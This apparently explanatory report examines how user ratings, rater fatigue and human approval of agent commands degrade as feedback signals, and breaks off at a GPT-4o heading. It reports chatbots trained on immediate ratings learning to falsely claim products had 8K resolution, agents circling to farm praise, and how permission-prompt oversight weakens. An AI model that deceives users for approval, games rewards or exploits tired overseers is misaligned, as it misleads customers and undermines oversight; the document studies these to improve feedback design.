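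In a seven-day test on about 5% of the platform's traffic, the questionnaire's satisfaction measure rose by 0.9% in one setting and 0.5% in another, while dissatisfaction fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. These improvements are small and describe only the people who answered. The researchers found that users engaged more than usual with the videos they called satisfying and less with the ones they disliked, which suggests that they answered sincerely, but people who ignored the question may have felt differently.

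### When the silent differ from those who answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer feel differently from those who don't. Without that difference, a low response rate would only make the results less precise. Suppose the shop's assistant sends 10,000 replies and 80% of them satisfy the customer. Satisfied customers rate the reply 0.1% of the time, and dissatisfied customers 1% of the time. The 8,000 satisfied customers give 8 thumbs up, and the 2,000 dissatisfied ones give 20 thumbs down. Only 8 of the 28 votes are positive, so satisfaction appears to be 29%.

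If s is the true share of satisfied customers, p is their response rate and q is the response rate of dissatisfied customers, then

apparent satisfaction = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

The number of replies does not appear in this formula. After 10 million replies, the shop will have 8,000 thumbs up and 20,000 thumbs down, which is still 29% positive. With 28 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 45%, wide enough to make a careful analyst hesitate to trust the figure. With 28,000 votes, it narrows to 28.0% to 29.1%, and the shop becomes very confident in a wrong figure. Doubling both response rates doesn't help either, because only their ratio matters.

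Thumbs ratings are often mostly positive, so the users who respond are not always the unhappy ones. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in about two and a half times as many conversations as satisfaction. But in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), 76% of the votes on Claude's answers were positive in October 2024, and 73% in November. Likes also outnumbered dislikes on the AI reviewer's comments.

None of these figures shows the direction of the bias, because nobody knows how the users who didn't vote felt. If 75% of votes were thumbs up, 86% of users would be satisfied if satisfied users were half as likely to vote as dissatisfied ones, but only 60% if they were twice as likely.

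*Who's in Charge?* warns that the voters selected themselves but treats changes over time as informative. This is reasonable only while satisfied and dissatisfied customers keep voting at the same rates. Suppose the shop makes its thumbs-up button more prominent and satisfied customers begin to vote twice as often. The next 10,000 replies are no better than the previous 10,000, but they receive 16 thumbs up and 20 down, and apparent satisfaction rises from 29% to 44%.

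The shop would do better to pick 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations at random and ask those customers for a rating. They can still ignore the question, but it may reach people who would never have looked for a button. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 15% of the dissatisfied ones answer, the shop gets 80 positive answers and 30 negative ones. Apparent satisfaction is then 73%, which is still too low but much closer to the true figure. Random selection helps little if hardly anyone answers, as at Kuaishou.

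True satisfaction could be anywhere from 8%, if all 890 customers who didn't answer were dissatisfied, to 97%, if they were all satisfied. To narrow this range, the shop could choose 100 of these customers at random and offer each a $5 voucher for an answer. If nearly all accept, about 81 will be satisfied. Applying that share to all 890 and adding the 80 earlier positive answers gives an estimate of 80%, give or take about seven points, for at most $500. Some bias will remain if anyone refuses the voucher.

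Weighting costs less but assumes that, within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to vote. For example, half of the 10,000 replies might go to regular customers, of whom 90% are satisfied, and half to new customers, of whom 70% are. Regulars vote 0.2% of the time and new customers 1% of the time, whatever they think of the reply. The shop receives 9 thumbs up and 1 down from regulars, and 35 up and 15 down from new customers, for an apparent satisfaction of 73%. Because each group received half the replies, the shop can average the two groups' satisfaction rates to get the correct 80%.

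This works because satisfied and dissatisfied customers within each group were equally likely to vote. In the original example they weren't, and knowing who was a regular would not have helped. The shop could correct those votes only if it knew how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers each voted, and it would need a survey like the one with the vouchers to find out.

Paid raters can also check the replies. At $2.50 a rating, $500 buys one rating for each of 200 randomly chosen replies, even when the customer was too busy to give one. But the raters can't tell whether the refund arrived.

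Skewed votes are still useful for finding faults. Researchers examined the AI reviewer comments that users had disliked and found that 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable demands for detail. A developer can fix such problems without knowing how common they are among all comments, though skewed votes don't give a reliable satisfaction rate. Training on the votes carries further risks, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed.

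### Where to ask, how often, and what to promise

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed advice on design in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration with eBay. They inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. They had 24 eBay employees assess a selection of the feedback tools, then tested their own prototype with 13 eBay buyers and sellers.

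All 13 participants noticed thumbs placed directly below the AI's output, but some missed them when they were on top of an image. The researchers advise against hiding them in a menu or behind a long press. A short label such as "Share feedback" made them easier to spot. When a reply contained both text and product listings, people disagreed about what they were rating, so the label should name the part being rated.

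Thumbs worked less well for serious problems. Some participants saw them as a simple vote and looked for another way to report harmful content, so Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option. They also suggest following a thumbs rating with six to eight common reasons and a comment box, all optional. Users who think they must explain their rating may close the form, and the developer then loses the rating too.

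When the shop asks for a rating matters as well as where it asks. A customer can't judge a refund that hasn't arrived, and people who can't check an answer can only say whether they liked it. The shop should therefore ask about tone right after the conversation and about the refund a few days later.

The shop has less evidence for deciding how often to ask, because none of these researchers varied the frequency of requests and measured the result. It can at least work out how few requests it needs. Leaving non-response bias aside, it needs about 400 answers to estimate satisfaction to within four points, which means 4,000 requests at a 10% response rate. If it handles 100,000 conversations a month, it has to ask in only one of every 25 and can easily avoid asking anyone twice. It could also pick some customers at random who never see the question, then compare how often they and the other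 customers come back. This would measure how much goodwill the requests lose, which the MovieLens experiment did not do.

Most products in the eBay review gave users no indication of what happens to their feedback. When a product did offer a reason for giving feedback, it was often something like "your feedback will help improve the model", which describes a benefit to the company. Several participants doubted that anyone would read their comments. They became more confident when the form listed faults specific to AI, because the list made it seem that the company had thought about what to do with the answers.

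Frik and colleagues recommend telling users how they will benefit from giving feedback, who can see it and what data is sent with it. Many participants expected the AI's output to be sent with a thumbs-down, but only two thought that details such as their location or purchase history might be sent too. The researchers observed people working through imagined problems and did not measure response rates, so it is uncertain how many more users would give feedback if they were told these things.

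Whatever the developer promises has to be true. If the shop only adds a thumbs-down to a monthly average, it shouldn't suggest that someone will look into the complaint. If a thumbs-down leads a staff member to check the refund, the shop should say so next to the button, because that gives the customer a reason to press it.

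## How judgement gets worse with repetition

Customers who tire of questions can ignore them, but raters and operators have to keep answering because it is their job. When they lose interest, they give just as many answers but with less care, which survey researchers call careless responding. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) describes people who answer a long questionnaire accurately up to a certain item and carelessly after it. A developer who only counts the labels delivered won't notice the drop in quality.

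### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling project in which agreement between annotators fell from batch to batch. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they worked separately through seven batches of 500, and the software logged the time of every label.

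Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students gave the same label to roughly 94% of tweets at the start and roughly 70% at the end. Kappa fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64. For the whole project it was 0.76, which is "excellent" by a common convention, so anyone who calculated it only at the end would have missed the decline.

Tiredness seems the natural explanation, but the students' labels became only a little more repetitive than careful work would produce. Runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 to 1.5 tweets in training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear rise for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were labelling automatically. However, with the mix of labels in the finished dataset, a careful rater who saw the tweets in random order would average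 runs of about 1.6.

Speed was a poor guide to quality. The students took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement stayed high. By the time agreement dropped sharply, their pace had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on the ones they didn't. The researchers couldn't explain the decline by the difficulty of the tweets either. Long tweets had about the same agreement as the rest, and so did tweets that language-detection software flagged as possibly being in another language.

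The best predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

This gap averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, possibly because of the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of the first quarter, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. The students probably fitted the labelling around their coursework. Tiredness, outside pressure and scattered schedules could all have increased together, and a single project with three raters isn't enough to separate their effects.

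The kappa of 0.98 is also suspiciously high. For three people to label the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, they must have worked almost in step, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another but couldn't stop them from talking. If they talked, kappa would have fallen once they began working apart, even if nobody was tired. Abdulmumin and colleagues offer a more innocent explanation, that people who label at the same time have similar energy and treat borderline cases alike. They recommend giving raters a fixed period to finish each batch. This is inexpensive and would probably raise agreement, but if the extra agreement came from conversation, the labels would not necessarily be more accurate.

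### Judgements that were never stable

A rater can also be inconsistent without being tired. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of such ratings (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

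The researchers then sorted 44 of these cases, all involving identical exchanges, by likely cause. In 25 of them, including the greeting, they concluded that the rater had no real preference. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot and weighed different things each time. For example, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. The score changes are solid evidence that the ratings were unstable, but the causes are the researchers' interpretation.

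Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people scored prompts for harmfulness. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. Part of the link between inconsistency and low scores could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. The researchers leave open whether a reward model would improve if developers filtered out inconsistent raters.

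Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who passed attention checks and did well on clear-cut items. If they are right, rest will fix only part of the problem. A rater who has no view on a greeting won't form one after a break, so the developer would do better to leave such items out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the work can also change what raters prefer. Someone who reads about abuse and self-harm for weeks might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no direct evidence of this and rely mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, acknowledging that much less is known publicly about people who compare chatbot answers. They propose testing whether raters' preference for validating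 answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen, but only developers and their suppliers have the records to check this.

### Does asking more cause careless answers?

To find out whether a heavier workload causes careless answers, researchers have to assign workloads at random. Psychologists have done this with students who answer questions on a phone about their mood and activities. Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, in *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, randomly assigned 163 students in Belgium to answer either 30 or 60 questions at a time, three, six or nine times a day, for two weeks.

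Students with the longer questionnaire rated the burden 0.62 points higher on a seven-point scale and their own attention 0.24 points lower. They also completed fewer questionnaires. In the researchers' model, a woman who received three a day would complete 89% of them with the short version and 84% with the long one. Asking more often had no clear effect on any of these measures. However, the researchers paid €80 to students they contacted nine times a day and €40 to those they contacted three times, and the extra money may have kept people motivated.

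Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated carelessness from the time students spent on each screen. By this measure, students contacted more often answered more carelessly, and their carelessness increased faster from day to day, while the length of the questionnaire made no difference. The estimates were not substantially related to the students' own reports of attention, their results on attention checks or the number of questionnaires they missed.

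Other experiments are inconclusive. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden* (Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke, 2021) found that students felt more burdened by nine questionnaires a day than by three, but did not skip a larger share of them. Hasselhorn's dissertation, *The effects of design choices in ambulatory assessment studies on participant burden*, reports that they didn't answer more carelessly either. In a separate experiment, Hasselhorn and colleagues gave students either 33 or 82 questions at a time. Students given 82 didn't feel more burdened, but their mood ratings varied less from one occasion to the next, possibly because they had stopped making fine distinctions.

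People speed up when they answer the same questions repeatedly. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, show that 706 adults took 32% less time per questionnaire by the end of a week, with most of the drop over the first nine questionnaires. This could simply be practice. Stone and colleagues also cite a study in which extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires, which is more worrying, but they stress that not all studies show such a rise.

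A developer can't use these experiments to set a safe daily number of comparisons, because the participants described their own lives, whereas a rater has to read two unfamiliar answers and decide which is better. But the two analyses of the Belgian data show how much a finding about fatigue can depend on the method of measurement. A developer could run a similar experiment with its own raters, randomly assigning them to sessions of one, two or four hours and comparing their accuracy on questions with known answers.

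### What noisy labels cost

Suppose 60% of customers would prefer the shop assistant's new answers to its old ones, and the developer hires raters to find this out. If each rater independently records the wrong choice with probability e, the expected share of votes for the new answers is

recorded share = 0.6 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × e

At an error rate of 10%, the recorded share is 58%. At 30%, it is only 54%. Errors shrink the lead over an even split by a factor of 1 − 2e. The uncertainty in a poll falls only with the square root of the number of votes, so to see the smaller lead just as clearly, the developer needs

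labels needed = labels needed without errors ÷ (1 − 2e)²

The table shows how many labels the shop's developer needs before the lead is twice its standard error, at $2.50 a label.

| Error rate | Recorded share | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100 | $250 |
| 10% | 58% | 156 | $390 |
| 20% | 56% | 278 | $695 |
| 30% | 54% | 625 | $1,563 |
| 40% | 52% | 2,500 | $6,250 |

Raters who are wrong 30% of the time have to supply four times as many labels as raters who are wrong 10% of the time to provide the same information. If a rater's error rate rises from 10% to 30% during a shift, a label from the end of the shift costs as much as one from the start but is worth only a quarter as much. At a 50% error rate, the labels are random, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

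A rater who guesses will be right half the time, so someone who guesses on 60% of the pairs and judges the others perfectly will have an error rate of 30%. A rater's judgement can therefore get much worse before the error rate looks alarming.

Buying more labels corrects for raters' errors only if the errors are independent and don't favour one side. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of errors that do favour one side. If 20% of the labels come from raters whose state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall vote shifts by 3 points, however many labels the developer buys. Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, the result is only about as precise as one from 48 independent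 raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers.

### Raters who pass the work to a language model

A bored or hurried rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The developer then pays $2.50 for a label that it could have bought from an AI judge for much less, and records it as a human preference. Many of the usual warning signs are missing, because the labels don't become more erratic towards the end of a shift and two raters who use the same chatbot tend to agree with each other.

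Abdulmumin and colleagues didn't suspect the students in the Setswana project of using models, but their tests of the models give an idea of the damage this could do. GPT-5, given a few examples, matched the students' final labels on 62.5% of the test tweets. If all three students had secretly used it, kappa could have been close to 1 even though more than a third of the labels would have differed from the ones they actually chose. Some of those differences may be the students' own mistakes, and newer models may do better, but a developer who wanted to know what people think would still be getting a model's answers.

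A developer can check whether raters are using chatbots by mixing in questions that people usually get right and current models get wrong, although it will have to replace these questions as models improve. It can also phone raters now and then to ask why they chose an answer. Raters are more likely to follow a rule against using chatbots if they have enough paid time to read the answers themselves.

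### Approving an agent's actions

A single careless approval can do more damage than one bad label among thousands, because it can let a harmful action through. Much of the evidence on careless approval comes from coding agents, which ask a programmer's permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

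Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but even among fresh testers, about five in six missed the command. A break that fully restored tired testers' attention would only bring their refusal rate back to about 17%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

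The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. People might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. The company was also assessing its own product. It had an interest in manual review looking weak, because it published the results to support its decision to replace most approval prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

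In real use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. It is more informative to compare these prompts with plans, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something different, but people do seem willing to push back when a question concerns the task they care about. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

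People do much better when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a timed browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. But players knew they were looking for threats, which made up roughly 34% of the commands. Some did well only by refusing nearly every command. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

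The commands and the people also differed from those in Anthropic's study, so the rarity of threats may not explain the whole gap. Still, a company that trains its operators on exercises full of threats shouldn't expect them to do as well in ordinary work.

The earlier estimates of how long it takes to find rare mistakes assumed that the person spots every one. If operators miss some, each catch takes longer. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes 10 seconds and operators catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A dangerous command comes up about once every 2.8 hours of reviewing, so one catch takes about 20 hours, or $610 at $30 an hour, and about six other dangerous commands get through in the meantime. At the 5% catch rate that testers showed after 50 prompts, one catch takes 56 hours and 19 dangerous commands get through. If operators could catch 60% by spending 30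 seconds on each prompt, one catch would take 14 hours and so cost less, though nobody has shown that an extra 20 seconds would help that much.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can even make a system less safe. Suppose the shop's operator catches half of the wrong refunds when she checks 20 proposals a day but only a tenth when she checks 200. If the 20 riskiest proposals contain 60% of the wrong refunds, checking only those catches 30% of all the wrong refunds, while checking all 200 catches 10%. This works only if the shop can tell which proposals are risky. The paper's results come from a model of a reviewer, not an experiment with people, and the size of the effect depends on how fast real reviewers tire.

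### Fewer prompts or better support?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core weakness of checking actions one by one. It describes alternatives, including having people review a plan before the agent starts and flagging actions that can't be undone. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also let the operator change or complete an action instead of only approving or rejecting it.

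Some users have already changed how they supervise. In a February 2026 report, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that people who had used its coding agent for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also approve fewer actions individually. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users do so in more than 40% after 750 sessions. Resilient Cyber describes this as a deliberate change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical, saying in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more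 often".

The rise from 5% to 9% is hard to interpret because the agent can do more in a turn when nobody has to approve each step. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, they interrupt about as often per minute as beginners do. They may also be interrupting to correct the agent's approach to the task, which is little evidence that they would notice a dangerous command. And interrupting comes too late if the agent has already deleted files. Watching and stepping in is a sensible way to supervise work the user can undo, but a poor replacement for approving a payment or a deletion.

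Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the number of prompts is only part of the problem, because supervising an automated system also gradually weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are for the rare case that needs a person. If the shop's assistant handles every simple refund, the operator will see only the difficult ones and may have forgotten how to judge them.

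They therefore want developers and employers to support the people who supervise agents. An operator might write down her own decision before seeing the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't sway her. She might also review related actions together, and regularly do some of the work without AI to keep her skills. Employers should make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from approving it.

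Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge a result, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise actions along the way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would be enough. They answer that people rarely read explanations closely, and that no interface can make up for a session that is too long. They concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and doesn't test whether the proposed measures work together.

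In practice, Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic on a good deal. They also favour automatic checks where no human judgement is necessary, and limits on what an agent may do without approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment is a good argument against asking people to approve hundreds of routine commands, even allowing for the company's interest in the result. But it didn't test how well people judge the few prompts that remain once the routine ones are gone, where a loss of skill would do the most harm.

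### Catching the decline and slowing it

The most direct test is to mix in items whose correct answers the developer already knows. In the earlier example of 50,000 comparisons with three raters each, adding 5% more judgements would cost $18,750. A rater who judges 400 pairs a week would see 20 of these items. Suppose the developer looks into anyone who gets 14 or fewer right. A rater who is right 90% of the time would score that low in about 1% of weeks, while one who is right 70% of the time would do so in 58% of weeks. Two weeks of checks would catch about 83% of these weaker raters.

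The shop can test its operator in the same way by planting wrong refunds that cancel automatically if she approves them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Telling staff that some prompts are tests may usefully make them more alert, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the tests continue.

Many preference comparisons have no known answer, so the developer can show a rater the same pair twice, some days apart and with the two answers in the opposite order. If a is the share of repeated pairs on which the rater makes the same choice, and the errors are independent, then

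a = (1 − e)² + e², and so (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1

The developer can therefore work out how many extra labels the noise requires without knowing which choices were wrong, since the number of labels needed grows as 1 ÷ (2a − 1). A rater who repeats 82% of choices has an error rate of 10%, and one who repeats 58% has an error rate of 30%. People who remember their earlier choice will look more reliable than they are. Repeating comparisons also won't reveal mistakes that a rater makes every time, such as always preferring the longer answer, or show that a rater understands "helpful" differently from everyone else.

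Other signs cost almost nothing to collect, but each has an innocent explanation or a blind spot.

| Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Answers become faster | Practice also makes people faster |
| Long runs of the same label | Some labels are simply common |
| Agreement between raters falls | The items may be harder or the raters may have stopped conferring |
| Raters report paying less attention | Self-reports may not match other measures |
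| Raters fail an instruction to pick a certain answer | Few people fail, even when other measures suggest carelessness |
| An operator refuses fewer actions | The agent may have improved |

A very short review time is still good evidence of carelessness when nobody could have read the material that quickly. Two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a choice made after ten seconds is almost certainly careless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether operators take longer to review more complicated actions and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data against staff. An operator whose manager tracks review time can also leave a prompt open while doing something else.

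Regular breaks, shorter shifts and a change of task are sensible precautions, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether a rest would bring an operator's catch rate back up. The shop could test this by randomly assigning operators to take a break after either 25 or 100 prompts, then comparing how many planted refunds each group catches. It should also spread easy and hard cases evenly across the day, so that a run of difficult refunds in the afternoon isn't mistaken for fatigue.

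Paying raters per comparison gives them a reason to rush. A rater who earns $2.50 per comparison makes $30 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $150 an hour by spending one. Hourly pay removes this incentive but doesn't guarantee careful work; the Setswana students' agreement fell even though their university paid them by the hour. A developer can add a bonus for accuracy on the seeded items. It shouldn't pay for agreement with other raters, because people would then try to guess the popular answer instead of giving their own. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues say operators should not have targets that reward them for approving more actions.

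When a rater fails a check, the developer can keep the judgements made before the last check that rater passed and pay someone else to redo the later ones. This works because raters who become careless often start well.

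## When frequent feedback trains the wrong behaviour

Attentive raters and honest users can also train a system to do the wrong thing. Praise for every small step can add up to more than the reward for finishing a task. People may give feedback before they know the outcome. Training that optimises strongly for approval can also produce behaviour that wins users' approval without helping them. These problems have different remedies, and asking for feedback less often solves only some of them.

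### Why praise can stop an agent from finishing

A few years after TAMER, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, asked how far ahead an agent should look when its rewards come from a person. A reinforcement learning agent usually tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards. A discount factor, γ, sets how much the later ones count:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

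At γ = 1, a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. TAMER used γ = 0, so only the next reward counted.

Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each of the five steps to a goal, where the session ends. The robot earns 5. If it walks in circles near the goal instead, the trainer gives it an average of +0.5 a step, because some of those steps go the right way. Twenty steps of circling earn 10, and the total keeps growing as the robot circles. An agent that tries to maximize its total reward will therefore do best by never reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

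The problem arises because people like to praise. In records from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Some of these trainers were teaching Tetris programs that cleared almost no lines.

Discounting can make finishing worthwhile again. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the five steps to the goal are worth 4.1 and endless circling is worth 5.0. At γ = 0.7, the five steps are worth 2.8 and circling is worth 1.7. Finishing is worth more than circling when γ is below about 0.87.

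Knox and Stone first tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They used models of 19 trainers' feedback as the reward. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. They watched five of the failing agents and saw each one going round in a loop.

Those trainers had originally taught a short-sighted agent, and might have reacted differently to a far-sighted one. So in a second experiment, 42 people taught a robot to cross a small grid, with the discount factor, γ, set before they began. Their success still fell as γ rose. The groups had only seven to ten people each, but the difference between the lowest and highest values of γ was large. In 35 of the 42 resulting reward models, at least one loop gave a net positive reward. One trainer noticed that praise did little and that only punishment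 worked.

A short-sighted agent avoids the loops, but it learns only which steps the trainer likes. If something blocks its usual route, it can't use the goal to work out another. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that letting the task continue after the agent reaches the goal often helps. If the robot in the example returns to the start each time it arrives and goes on collecting rewards, 20 steps spent repeatedly reaching the goal earn 20, while 20 steps of circling still earn 10. People successfully trained far-sighted agents this way. But the problem returned when the agent mostly updated its estimates for situations close to its current one, as it might have to in a more complicated world.

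Such a loop can't arise when a reward model gives one score to a whole chatbot answer, but it can when an agent works in many steps. If the shop's developer gave its assistant a point for every friendly message and added up the points, a 20-message conversation that never led to a refund would score higher than a five-message one that did.

### People grade on a curve

Adding up feedback also assumes that the same action always deserves the same rating. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people don't rate that way. The researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones, rating each step from −50 to +50. They had scripted the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every group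 saw the dog take the same roundabout but permitted route.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average rating of its first step in the third |
|---|---|
| Walked straight through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the same roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

Only the first group differed significantly from the others. People praised a mediocre step if they had seen worse steps, and marked it down if they had seen better steps or no progress.

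Any method that treats a rating as the fixed worth of an action breaks down, because the ratings of one action change as the learner improves. Trainers also praise an action less once the agent has learned it, which may be deliberate or due to fatigue, and a falling number of ratings doesn't show which. MacGlashan and colleagues built a case in which reduced praise made a TAMER robot unlearn a correct response. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for that, it moved forward. The robot's model had predicted a large reward for staying, so one small reward lowered that estimate below the value of moving.

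Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a comment on the agent's current behaviour:

advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the agent does now

Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of +1 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best, the middle action has an advantage of −1. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback, less likely after negative feedback, and makes no change without feedback, so the trainer can then stop praising the best action without undoing what the agent has learned.

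One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER worked for only the three simplest. Ordinary users may do worse, because this trainer knew the method well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a follow-up, Deep COACH, which applied the idea to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. The mathematical guarantee behind COACH holds only if people's ratings match the advantage, so a trainer who keeps praising a robot for circling will still teach it to circle.

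Votes on chatbot answers probably have the same weakness. A customer used to excellent replies may press thumbs-down on one that would have pleased her a year earlier, so a developer shouldn't pool old and new votes as if they were on the same scale. Preference comparisons avoid part of this problem.

### Judging before the outcome

A customer who rates an assistant's advice immediately is rating how she expects it to turn out, and the assistant's own words shaped that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. They trained small language models as shopping advisers. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the full list of features. One version, trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution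 when none did. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell.

In the other version, a second language model simulated what happened after the purchase, and the evaluator saw this outcome before giving a verdict. The simulation need not be perfect. It doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its score by misleading the customer about the product.

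The customers in training were also language models, but the researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could return it. The utility score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

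| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, even after collecting thousands more. The test favoured hindsight, because a single fact determined whether the purchase was good and participants were assigned a requirement to shop for. Simulating the results of medical or career advice would be much harder. The shop wouldn't need to simulate anything, because its records show within days whether a refund has arrived.

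### What OpenAI said about GPT-4o

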